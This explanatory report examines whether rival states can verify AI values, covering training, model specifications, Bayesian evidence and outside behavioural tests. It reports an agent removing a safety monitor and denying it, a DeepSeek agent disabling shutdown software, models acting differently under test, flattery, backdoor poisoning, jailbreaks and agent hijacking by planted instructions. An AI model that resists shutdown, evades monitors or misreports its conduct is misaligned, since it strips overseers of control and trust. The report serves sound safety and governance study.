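# Can rival states verify the values trained into each other's AI systems?

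## What would a state have to check to know another state's AI values?

Verifying another state's AI values means finding out from outside, possibly against resistance, how its AI systems tend to act. This is now a practical problem because governments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, for intelligence analysis, military planning and programming. One state's models can harm another through their behavior as well as their capabilities. The United States and China are the main case because their companies build most of the leading models.

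Here, a model's "values" are the stable dispositions that training gives it about what to pursue, refuse and defer to. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, as distinct from an ability. The definition leaves open whether the model feels or wants anything.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) uses the word for any process by which states assess each other's compliance, which includes what others call monitoring. This section distinguishes the two. Monitoring means collecting information, such as by counting chips in a data centre or sending a model test questions. Verification adds a judgement about whether that information is enough to conclude that the other party keeps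 its commitment. Punishing a breach is enforcement, which is separate from both. Below, the inspecting state is the one seeking evidence, and the inspected state is the one whose system is being examined.

### How dispositions get into a model

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each error. The resulting model can continue almost any text, in the voice of a diplomat or a swindler, but it does not yet behave like one consistent assistant.

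Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, narrows that range. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, explains that developers usually train the model first on instructions paired with good responses, then on preferences. In the most common version of preference training, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher. An AI system guided by written principles can also compare the answers.

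Those principles may come from a model specification, a document stating how the developer wants its model to behave. Some developers and researchers also train models on texts about a specification, between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews this work. In some experiments, the effect of this training carried over to unfamiliar situations and survived later training, but the evidence on robustness is mixed.

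An inspector would want to know which stage of training matters most, because that decides which records to ask for. The evidence so far points to the later stages. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers put descriptions of a desired character into the training text from the beginning. At the end of pretraining, that model scored 52.1% on a test of agreement with a constitution, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that chance could explain. Most of the difference appeared only after fine-tuning. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked which questions lead a model to give way to a user's contrary opinion. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern as the finished model, the median after pretraining was 0.03 across 29 model families, so an inspector who saw only the pretraining data would have learned very little about that habit.

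A new owner can also change the dispositions of a finished model. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download, run and alter its weights), for legal and other professional work, partly towards a constitution of their own. Its score on their test of political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, although the whole programme, including staff and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million.

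The last influence is the standing instructions that a deployer can put in front of every conversation. These affect a model's behavior without changing its weights. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five assigned personas and scored the values that the 25 combinations displayed. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation and the underlying model for 21%. So the models have dispositions that persist across instructions, but anyone who examines a model without its instructions will miss a large influence on the values it displays.

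### Why the weights do not settle the matter

Treating values as dispositions has philosophical precedent. On the view that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls narrow dispositionalism, to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions, and conscious experience is not required. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues instead that a stable pattern of output is not enough for a value, which must belong to an agent's model of itself and not simply change with the prompt. This dispute matters less for verification than it might seem because, as Harack and colleagues point out, inspectors would have nothing to observe under an agreement about intentions or beliefs. But it is fair to require stability, since a model that answers differently whenever someone rephrases the question has no disposition on the point worth certifying.

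A model's dispositions exist somewhere in its weights, but inspectors could not read them there the way an auditor can find the rules a programmer wrote into ordinary software. A model learns its behaviour from data, and no particular line of code contains the rule "obey the operator".

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of the time, the raw weights of two small language models and told it that one was poisoned. A trigger word made the poisoned model write gibberish. Astra had to inspect the weights directly, without running any code. It picked out the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when the poison was added at the end, which is not clearly better than guessing. It never found the trigger or described what the poisoned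 model did. The two small models had 190 million weights each, about a two-thousandth of the number in Qwen3.5-397B.

Interpretability methods, which read a model's internal workings, are more useful than inspecting its raw numbers, but they are not yet decisive. In *AuditBench* (2026), auditing tools that used a model's internal activity found hidden behaviours less often than the best tools that only questioned the model. Internal structure can also mislead. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, before and after its alignment training. The training made the model's political output neutral by disconnecting a partisan internal structure from the output, but left the structure in place. An inspector who found only that structure would have misjudged how the model behaves, although the structure might still indicate how it would behave after a little tampering.

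A state can't rely on asking the model about its values. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what the models did. It found that the descriptions were about AI systems in general and tended to favour the model giving them.

### What a rival might want to know

The most basic thing to check is whether a system accepts human control. An agent ordered to stop halfway through reorganising a military supply network might halt, or it might treat the order as an obstacle to its task. Some developers address this in writing. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), for example, Anthropic's constitution ranks safety, including not undermining human oversight, above its other goals. Foreign governments have a stake in this because an uncontrolled system could cause damage across borders. Baker and colleagues add that a state that takes precautions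 alone may weaken its own industry and still be at risk from systems built elsewhere.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how models behave in a crisis. It put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, asking every version of every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both are Chinese models, so a government would be wrong to assume that all Chinese models behave alike in a crisis. Answers also varied when the same question was repeated, and all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

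A model's behavior also changes with its circumstances. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play leaders of rival nuclear powers. None ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no deadline and won three-quarters of those that had one, partly because it became far more aggressive when time was running out. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and simulated games differ from real crises, but this sensitivity to circumstances is still worrying. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model may still draft the options those humans see, so an adversary trying to predict their next move would want to know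 which options the model tends to favor.

A government that runs a foreign model on its own networks would instead have to check whether the model secretly serves its maker. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish two forms of this. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A model with a secret loyalty works for someone else's interests across many situations, without needing a trigger. Their leading example is a coding agent that plants subtle security flaws only when it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for a full secret loyalty, but that backdoors were already feasible.

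A model's political line is the most visible of these dispositions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, diverged from the comparison models in all ten question categories. The comparison models were mostly Western, so diverging from them does not show that DeepSeek-R1's answers were false. When a model is used in another country to draft briefings, news summaries and schoolwork, its slant enters those texts. Banerjee and Aarne nonetheless rank systematic bias as the least worrying kind of subversion, because ordinary testing can catch it.

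### Five claims to check

When a government says "our model has these values, and here is the document that describes them", it is really making five claims.

1. The published document is the one really used.
2. Training followed it.
3. The resulting model has the dispositions described.
4. The model in use is the model examined.
5. No other, undeclared model does the work that matters.

An invented case shows how these checks depend on each other. Norvia's general staff uses a model named Lantern to draft options in a crisis. Norvia publishes a specification under which Lantern must always include a way to de-escalate and must stop when an officer tells it to. Norvia's rival, Estmark, wants to know whether to believe the specification.

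Lantern's developers may work from a longer, secret text that drops the de-escalation rule on military networks. Estmark could then obtain flawless proof that training followed "the specification" without learning which rules Lantern was trained on, because Estmark would have a different document. Or the document may be genuine, but the officers who graded Lantern's answers during training preferred bold plans, and the model learned from their grades rather than the text.

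Even if the document is genuine and Norvia faithfully used it to train Lantern, Lantern may still offer de-escalation in calm exercises and drop it when a deadline is close. Training methods are also a poor guide to behaviour. *ContextAdapt* (2026) grouped models by their publicly described training approach and found wide differences in behaviour within the same group, though the groups were coarse and one held only two models.

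Even if Norvia's model Lantern passes every test, Estmark would have to check that the version Norvia deploys is the one its inspectors tested. Norvia could fine-tune Lantern the week after the inspectors leave and install that copy at its general staff. Real deployments already show gaps of this kind. The copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service, for example, did not share the original's divergence on Chinese topics. Finally, Estmark would have to check which models Norvia uses for which tasks. Everything Norvia has said about Lantern may be true, but Norvia may use Lantern to write press releases and a model Estmark has never heard of to draft its war plans.

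Baker and colleagues argue that a verification arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest check, because a cheater has to evade only one and will pick the one least likely to catch it. Uncertainty also accumulates across the claims, even without cheating. If Estmark were 90% sure of each of the five claims, given that the ones before it held, it would be only 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

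Of the five claims, only the one about undeclared models asserts that something does not exist. Norvia can show inspectors a declared model, meaning one it has acknowledged and offered for checking. Absence is harder to show. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can give a convincing account of what one team does and still have no easy way to prove that no other team exists. But some inputs, such as computing power, are finite. The more of a country's known computing power the declared work accounts for, the less is left for a hidden model.

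Some questions can be answered without checking all five claims. A ministry that wants to know the political line of an open-weight model can download it and test the copy it intends to run, without relying on the maker's documents. The first two claims still matter in other cases, because tests sample a limited number of situations and the most important situation may be one that no tester thought of. Knowing how a developer trained the model gives some basis for guessing what it will do there.

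### What makes evidence credible

Evidence is credible if a cheating state could not produce it as easily as an honest one. A published specification is not credible evidence on its own, because a state can publish an insincere one just as easily as a sincere one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the idea exact. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if compliant ÷ probability of the evidence if cheating)

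The prior odds are the odds of compliance before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the evidence should change the odds. If compliant and non-compliant states would produce the evidence equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

The following Lantern example uses illustrative numbers. Estmark thinks Norvia is equally likely to be complying or cheating, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Norvia invites Estmark to question Lantern through a public website. A compliant Norvia would pass this test 95% of the time, while a cheating Norvia, which has carefully prepared the public version, would pass 90% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a pass raises Estmark's confidence that Norvia is complying from 50% to about 51%.

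Norvia then allows a more intrusive inspection. Inspectors may choose, without notice, any machine the general staff uses and test the model running on it. Even a compliant state's model sometimes fails, so suppose a compliant Norvia would pass 90% of the time and a cheating one 15%. A pass is now six times as likely if Norvia is compliant. If Estmark again starts from even odds, a pass raises the odds of compliance to 6 to 1, or about 86%. That is short of the 90% that Baker and colleagues mention as a level an inspector might accept. A more suspicious Estmark, starting at 1 to 4, would reach only 60% on the same evidence. From even odds, a failed test would still leave about a one-in-ten chance that Norvia was compliant.

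Passing two visits would give odds of 36 to 1, or 97%, if the results were independent. They rarely would be, because a cheater who has found a way around one visit has probably found a way around the next.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability that a cheating state would pass. Harack and colleagues assume a "covert adversary", which follows the procedure only where breaking it would risk detection. Estmark therefore has to estimate how often such an adversary's best available deception would pass, and it may not know what that deception is.

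### Two possible deceivers

The deception discussed so far is by a government, which can forge documents, swap models or hide a data centre. People inside the government know what it is doing and can reveal it, and the swaps and buildings may leave traces.

A model can also mislead the people checking it, possibly including its own developer. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an international scientific assessment, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Banerjee and Aarne describe the extreme case, a model that deliberately hides its aims from evaluators and pursues them once deployed. This may result from an accident in training or from an outsider's tampering. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up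 to 13 billion weights, and a 2025 case in which a security researcher working alone planted one in DeepSeek-R1 by leaving text in public code repositories.

The calculation above considered only an honest Norvia and a cheating one, but Norvia could also be honest while Lantern is deceptive. Norvia's documents would then be genuine, its engineers would pass any interview, and the machine the inspectors pick at random would run exactly the model Norvia declared. This evidence is just as likely whether or not Lantern is deceiving everyone, so its likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1. Only evidence of how Lantern behaves can help, and it has to come from situations Lantern can't distinguish from real use. Here Norvia has as much reason as Estmark to want that evidence.

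## What do published model specifications prove?

The first of the five claims is that a developer really uses the document it publishes. Outsiders rarely get direct evidence of this, but one case came close. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how, in late 2025, an outsider named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own core values. The text was not in the model's standing instructions, so the model had apparently learned it in training. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed this, and in January 2026 Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution.

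The recital is better evidence than a press release because it was a leak that the company had not staged. But a state that expected such probing could train a model to recite a decoy document. Even if the recital is genuine, there could be a second document for a different model.

### What developers have published

OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in 2024 and planned to use it as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who do preference training (*Introducing the Model Spec*). The current version, dated 29 October 2026, centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need judgement for situations that their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI draws the boundaries, developers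 direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

The Spec applies to OpenAI's models in ChatGPT and in the interface that other companies build on. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them against it. But *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec does not fully describe the company's training or cover every internal policy distinction. So even a reader who trusts OpenAI entirely should assume that further internal rules exist.

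OpenAI's new Model Spec goes further than the old one on human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two and found a new section that requires the model to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that it is misaligned or that someone has compromised the oversight. The model may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. It must also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless told otherwise. OpenAI concedes that its models fall short of these requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, points out that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

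Anthropic limits *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to its mainline, general-access models and adds that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, both to produce synthetic training data and to rank answers. The constitution puts human oversight above the model's other aims and includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

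Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft open for public consultation, covers the company's own MAI models. It should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview published in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft mainly concerns human control. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that it requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so for now it is evidence only of the company's intentions.

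No Chinese developer appears to have published a specification as detailed as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models from six developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, but identified behavioural specifications only from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, November 2026) still counted only two leading laboratories with detailed specifications, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither work was meant as a survey of Chinese companies, so both may have missed one.

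### What governments require

In China, the state sets some of the rules that an American company might write into its own specification. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep their models from producing content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering it to the public.

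Since November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out tests for these duties. It lists 31 risks in five groups, the first of which is violations of core socialist values. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on one separate list and no more than 5% of those on another, which is meant to catch models that pass by refusing everything. The standard is formally voluntary, but it gives providers a template for the assessment. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the filing, but not their dossiers. A foreign government can therefore find out what the tests cover, but not how a particular model did.

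The US federal government has approached the values of models mainly as a customer. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to adapt their purchasing policies. A vendor can show compliance through documents such as specifications, standing instructions and test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights. Under the order, if an agency cancels a contract because the model breaks the principles, the vendor pays for taking the model out of service.

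Both sets of rules cover what models say, especially about politics. An inspector would learn almost nothing from them about whether a system stops on command or holds back in a crisis. They also leave out the systems that a rival worries about most. The Chinese measures apply only to models offered to the public in mainland China, and the American order allows exceptions for national security systems.

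Within their scope, such rules are some evidence of how a model will behave. DeepSeek-R1 diverged on subjects sensitive in China, as expected of a model whose developer is under the Chinese measures. The copy on Amazon's cloud didn't show this divergence. The rules bind a provider in a particular market and don't apply to the weights wherever they are run.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice, it doesn't bind the sender and the receiver can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still carry information, but only as far as the two sides' interests overlap. A costly signal requires a sacrifice that an honest sender can bear and a dishonest one can't.

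The overlap matters for reading a specification clause by clause. Take Norvia and its crisis-planning model Lantern again. Norvia wants Lantern to stop when Norvia's own officers tell it to, so its rival Estmark has some reason to believe that the clause on stopping is sincere. The clause on always offering a way to de-escalate is different. Norvia might like Estmark to believe in a restraint that its planners would find inconvenient, so its word on that clause is worth less. (Sincerity is also no guarantee of success, since Norvia may want an obedient Lantern and fail to build one.)

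The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make a signal costly. It can sink costs up front, as when it mobilises troops, or tie its hands by arranging to face consequences later if it breaks its word. A specification costs little to write, so its credibility has to come from the consequences its publisher would face if its conduct turned out not to match.

A small model shows when it does work. Let B be what Norvia gains if Estmark believes its specification, and L what Norvia loses if it appears to have lied. Let p be the chance that a cheating Norvia appears to have lied, and q the chance that an honest Norvia does, because of some accident or misreading. An honest Norvia publishes and a cheating one stays silent if

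qL < B < pL

Suppose the benefit of publishing, B, is 10 and the loss from looking like a liar, L, is 40. If an honest Norvia has a 5% chance of looking like a liar (q = 0.05), its expected loss is 2, so it publishes. If a dishonest Norvia's chance is only 10%, its expected loss is 4, so it publishes too and Estmark learns nothing. At 50%, the dishonest Norvia's expected loss is 20, so it doesn't publish, and publication becomes evidence of honesty. But if honest models often break their own specifications, q rises. At q = 0.3, even an honest Norvia expects to lose 12 and has no reason to publish.

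### What raises the cost of lying

Legal liability is the most obvious way to raise L. Consumer-protection laws punish companies for misleading claims about their products, but OpenAI presents its Spec as an aspiration, "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today", and an aspiration is hard to call misleading. The American procurement terms are stricter because a vendor that breaks them can be made to pay. Neither helps a foreign rival much, since it can't enforce another country's contracts. Norvia's government could also exempt its own general staff from any law it passed.

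Some promises in the Spec are easier to prove broken than others. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This promise is important because standing instructions matter so much, and a single leaked instruction could show that the company had broken it. But it covers only OpenAI's own products, so it doesn't apply to what a ministry does with a model on its own servers.

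Customers provide another check. Companies build products on the default behaviour that a specification describes, and some of them would notice if the developer had trained the model on a contrary text. But they would notice only discrepancies in the behaviour they use, and many people in Norvia could talk to the public version of Lantern every day without ever asking it to plan a blockade.

A company's staff see more than outsiders do. At OpenAI, anyone in the company can comment on the Spec or propose changes, and dozens of people have written parts of it. To train the same models on a different, secret text, the company would have to fool these people or keep them quiet. It would be much easier to hide a separate text for a military variant built by 20 engineers with security clearances, especially in a country that imprisons leakers. Estmark should therefore treat the silence of Norvia's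 engineers as evidence only if those engineers could safely speak.

A specification is also stronger evidence if it is published before training, because it can't have been written to fit the finished model. Anyone can write one afterwards that does fit, and the model will then pass every test of adherence even though the document didn't shape it. Microsoft's draft has the advantage of coming first if the company goes on to train on it. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour somewhere between the present and three months ahead. However, models will at first fall short of a specification written ahead of them, and an outsider may not be able to tell that kind of gap from deceit.

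### How closely models follow their specifications

Even companies that are presumably trying to follow their own specifications fall short of them. Ahmed and colleagues set a deliberately low bar by testing whether a developer's model follows the developer's own document when the same model acts as judge. They generated 2,360 test prompts, 20 for each of 118 statements in three specifications. Anthropic's models complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. The Google figure deserves little weight because the study tested much later Gemini models against a 2022 set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot.

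OpenAI has since published a test of its own. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. A second model grades each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 72% for compliance. GPT-5 Thinking scored 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The prompts are everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

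Rhodes and Singer, who work for Confidential Core AI, extracted rules from OpenAI's Spec, Anthropic's constitution and nine other documents. They tested models on each rule they kept, using four prompts that ranged from a plain request to adversarial pressure. GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the hard rules in OpenAI's Spec at least once. Claude Haiku broke none of the hard rules in Anthropic's constitution, and Claude Sonnet broke 9.1%.

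The 70.7% figure is less serious than it sounds. It counts a rule as broken if any one of the four prompts produced a violation, and the rate for single prompts is 36.2%. A rule is "hard" if its sentence contains a word such as "must" or "shall", so hard rules cover far more than catastrophic risks. The procedure also tended to drop qualifications from the rules, which inflates the number of violations. The judge was another Claude model. When Rhodes and Singer had judges from Google and OpenAI re-score a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's violation rate was 22.5% and 42.5%, compared with 35% from the original judge, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

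GPT-4o was also 16 months older than the version of the Spec used in the test. GPT-5.5, released after that version, broke the hard rules on 31.7% of prompts, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o on the same set. The two Claude models, which had no connection with OpenAI's document, broke them on 22.0% and 23.2%.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the trend is towards closer adherence, but the studies together suggest that q is not small. OpenAI gives several innocent reasons for a shortfall. Training lags behind revisions of the text, it can teach the wrong thing by accident, it can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere. If an honest developer's model breaks its rules on one prompt in ten, or one in three, then Estmark can't treat a broken rule as proof that Norvia lied. A pattern that is hard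 to explain by accident would be stronger evidence, such as a model that ignores one particular rule only on military topics.

### Can adherence reveal which document was used?

Rhodes and Singer's results suggest that it is hard to infer from a model's behaviour which text its developer trained it on. GPT-4o scored 12.3 points higher on Anthropic's constitution than on the specification of its own developer, OpenAI. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with no tie to either company, showed exactly the same gap. The parts of Anthropic's document that they tested were easier to comply with. After adjusting for this, they could not distinguish any model's advantage on its own developer's document from zero.

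Most specifications contain much the same requirements, including honesty and harmlessness, and a model can learn both without being trained on the text. So if Lantern passes a test on Norvia's published specification, Estmark learns something about how Lantern behaves (the third claim) but very little about whether the document is the real one.

Following an odd rule reveals more about a model's training than following an admirable one. The version of the Spec that Ahmed and colleagues used required the model to keep most refusals to a single sentence, with a brief apology and no commentary. Most models did badly on that rule, but OpenAI's did well. A habit that only one document prescribes is evidence that the document, or something like it, shaped the model. An inspecting state could look for such quirks, although a cheating state could easily train them in once it knew that inspectors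 were looking for them.

### Where specifications contradict themselves

Even a sincere document may fail to settle what a model should do. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to face a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The researchers put the requests to 12 models. On more than 70,000 of the requests, most of the models diverged substantially in their answers.

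Zhang and colleagues also checked the answers from OpenAI's five models against the Spec, reasoning that if five differing answers all break the rules, the rules themselves are probably at fault. All five models broke the rules on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that directly contradicted each other. Any two of the three AI judges agreed about 70% of the time, and overall agreement among the three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges had often read the same wording differently.

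Reading the Spec literally also produces odd results. Ahmed and colleagues found that models were marked down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because the Spec called for generic advice and a disclaimer.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when principles conflict, the choice between them is made in training, where annotators and algorithms have wide discretion over which answer ranks higher. This is a serious weakness in a specification as evidence for an inspecting state. Suppose Norvia's specification tells Lantern both to offer de-escalation and to respect the commander's intent. Norvia could train Lantern to favour the commander every time without departing from the published text. Estmark would need to see how the graders resolved the conflict, or at least a good number of worked examples, before it could learn much from the document about how Lantern would act in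 a crisis.

### The case for publishing anyway

A published specification is useful even if nobody believes it at first. OpenAI argues that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's Model Spec already ruled this out, so critics could show that the company had breached its own standard. OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted feedback signals. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed its safety monitor, and a week later it published a section on oversight under which nobody could defend such conduct as intended.

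Dated versions also let outsiders see when a developer retreats from a commitment. The Spec that OpenAI (2025) issued on 27 October 2025 named misaligned goals as a separate kind of risk, with the example of an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. Mowshowitz noticed that a later version folds this risk into a broader category of failures that originate with the model, and that users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which used to have the highest level of authority. Both changes may be harmless, but a rival's analysts could see them within days and ask about them.

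Between states, the benefit of publishing a specification would come later. Say Norvia's specification requires Lantern to obey orders to stop, and a year after publication a defector brings Estmark a log in which Lantern ignored one. Norvia can't answer that Lantern was meant to finish such tasks, as it could have without the specification. It has to dispute the log, admit a fault or admit that the specification was false. The specification barely changed Estmark's estimate when it was published, but it makes the log harder for Norvia to explain away.

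## What can outside tests of a rival's model show?

A government that doubts a rival's documents can test the rival's model. Such tests provide evidence about the third of the five claims, that the finished model has the dispositions described. They often need no permission, because anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models. Chinese developers also publish few safety results themselves. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. It could find published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results published by launch. The companies may have run other tests in private.

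### How to test a disposition

A behavioural evaluation judges a model by its outputs in chosen situations, so the tester first has to define the disposition as something observable. "Obeys its operator" is too vague, but a tester can count how often a model ignores an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a test of this kind for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. CAISI used AgentDojo, a framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task and simulated tools, then records whether it carries out the planted instructions instead.

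The choice of test situation can change the result greatly. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested agents running on a new DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, it did so in 2%. So whether Norvia's model Lantern accepts shutdown may depend on what its officers have told it beforehand, and Estmark has to test it both with and without an instruction to allow shutdown.

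The tester also has to repeat each situation, because models choose their words partly at random. In one British and American test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. Testers can nearly eliminate the randomness, which makes a result easier to reproduce but hides how often the model would act differently at the settings people use.

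Testers then have to grade the outputs. This is easy when the question is whether the shutdown software is still running. Whether an answer repeats a government's narrative is a matter of judgement, which testers often leave to another AI model with a written scoring guide. The results also need a comparison, because repeating a false claim in 5% of answers could be alarming or ordinary, depending on how other models answer the same questions.

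### Downloading a model or querying a service

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the open-weight model and ran it on its own servers, using the settings recommended by Z.ai, the Chinese developer. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. In a test like this, the developer can't see the questions, recognise the tester or swap the model halfway through. The tester can also retrain the copy to see how easily its dispositions change.

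However, users of Z.ai's own service may get different answers, because the company can put standing instructions in front of each conversation, filter the answers or run another version of the model. CAISI warns that tests through the service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model through the public service, so its results cover what customers were getting that month. But a provider sees every question and could give a known inspector's account a better-behaved model.

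A developer can hardly tamper with a test of downloaded weights, but the test covers only the published copy, not whatever model a military has installed on its own machines.

The United States can currently learn more about China's models than China can about American ones. The strongest American models are closed, and CAISI tests them through cloud services, sometimes in versions with safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. A Chinese institute would be unlikely to get the same access. But China could withdraw its models too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

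### What the American evaluations measured

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, 13 of which measured performance. The report also had three findings about how the models tend to behave.

The first was about hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the example of R1 trying to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

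When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

Finally, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong reports that, on one set of questions, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Because CAISI ran the weights itself, a filter on DeepSeek's website can't have caused the difference.

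The hijacking result bears on human control, since an officer can't rely on an agent that any stranger can redirect. But obeying strangers doesn't show that the agent is secretly loyal to Beijing, and weak security training would explain the result just as well.

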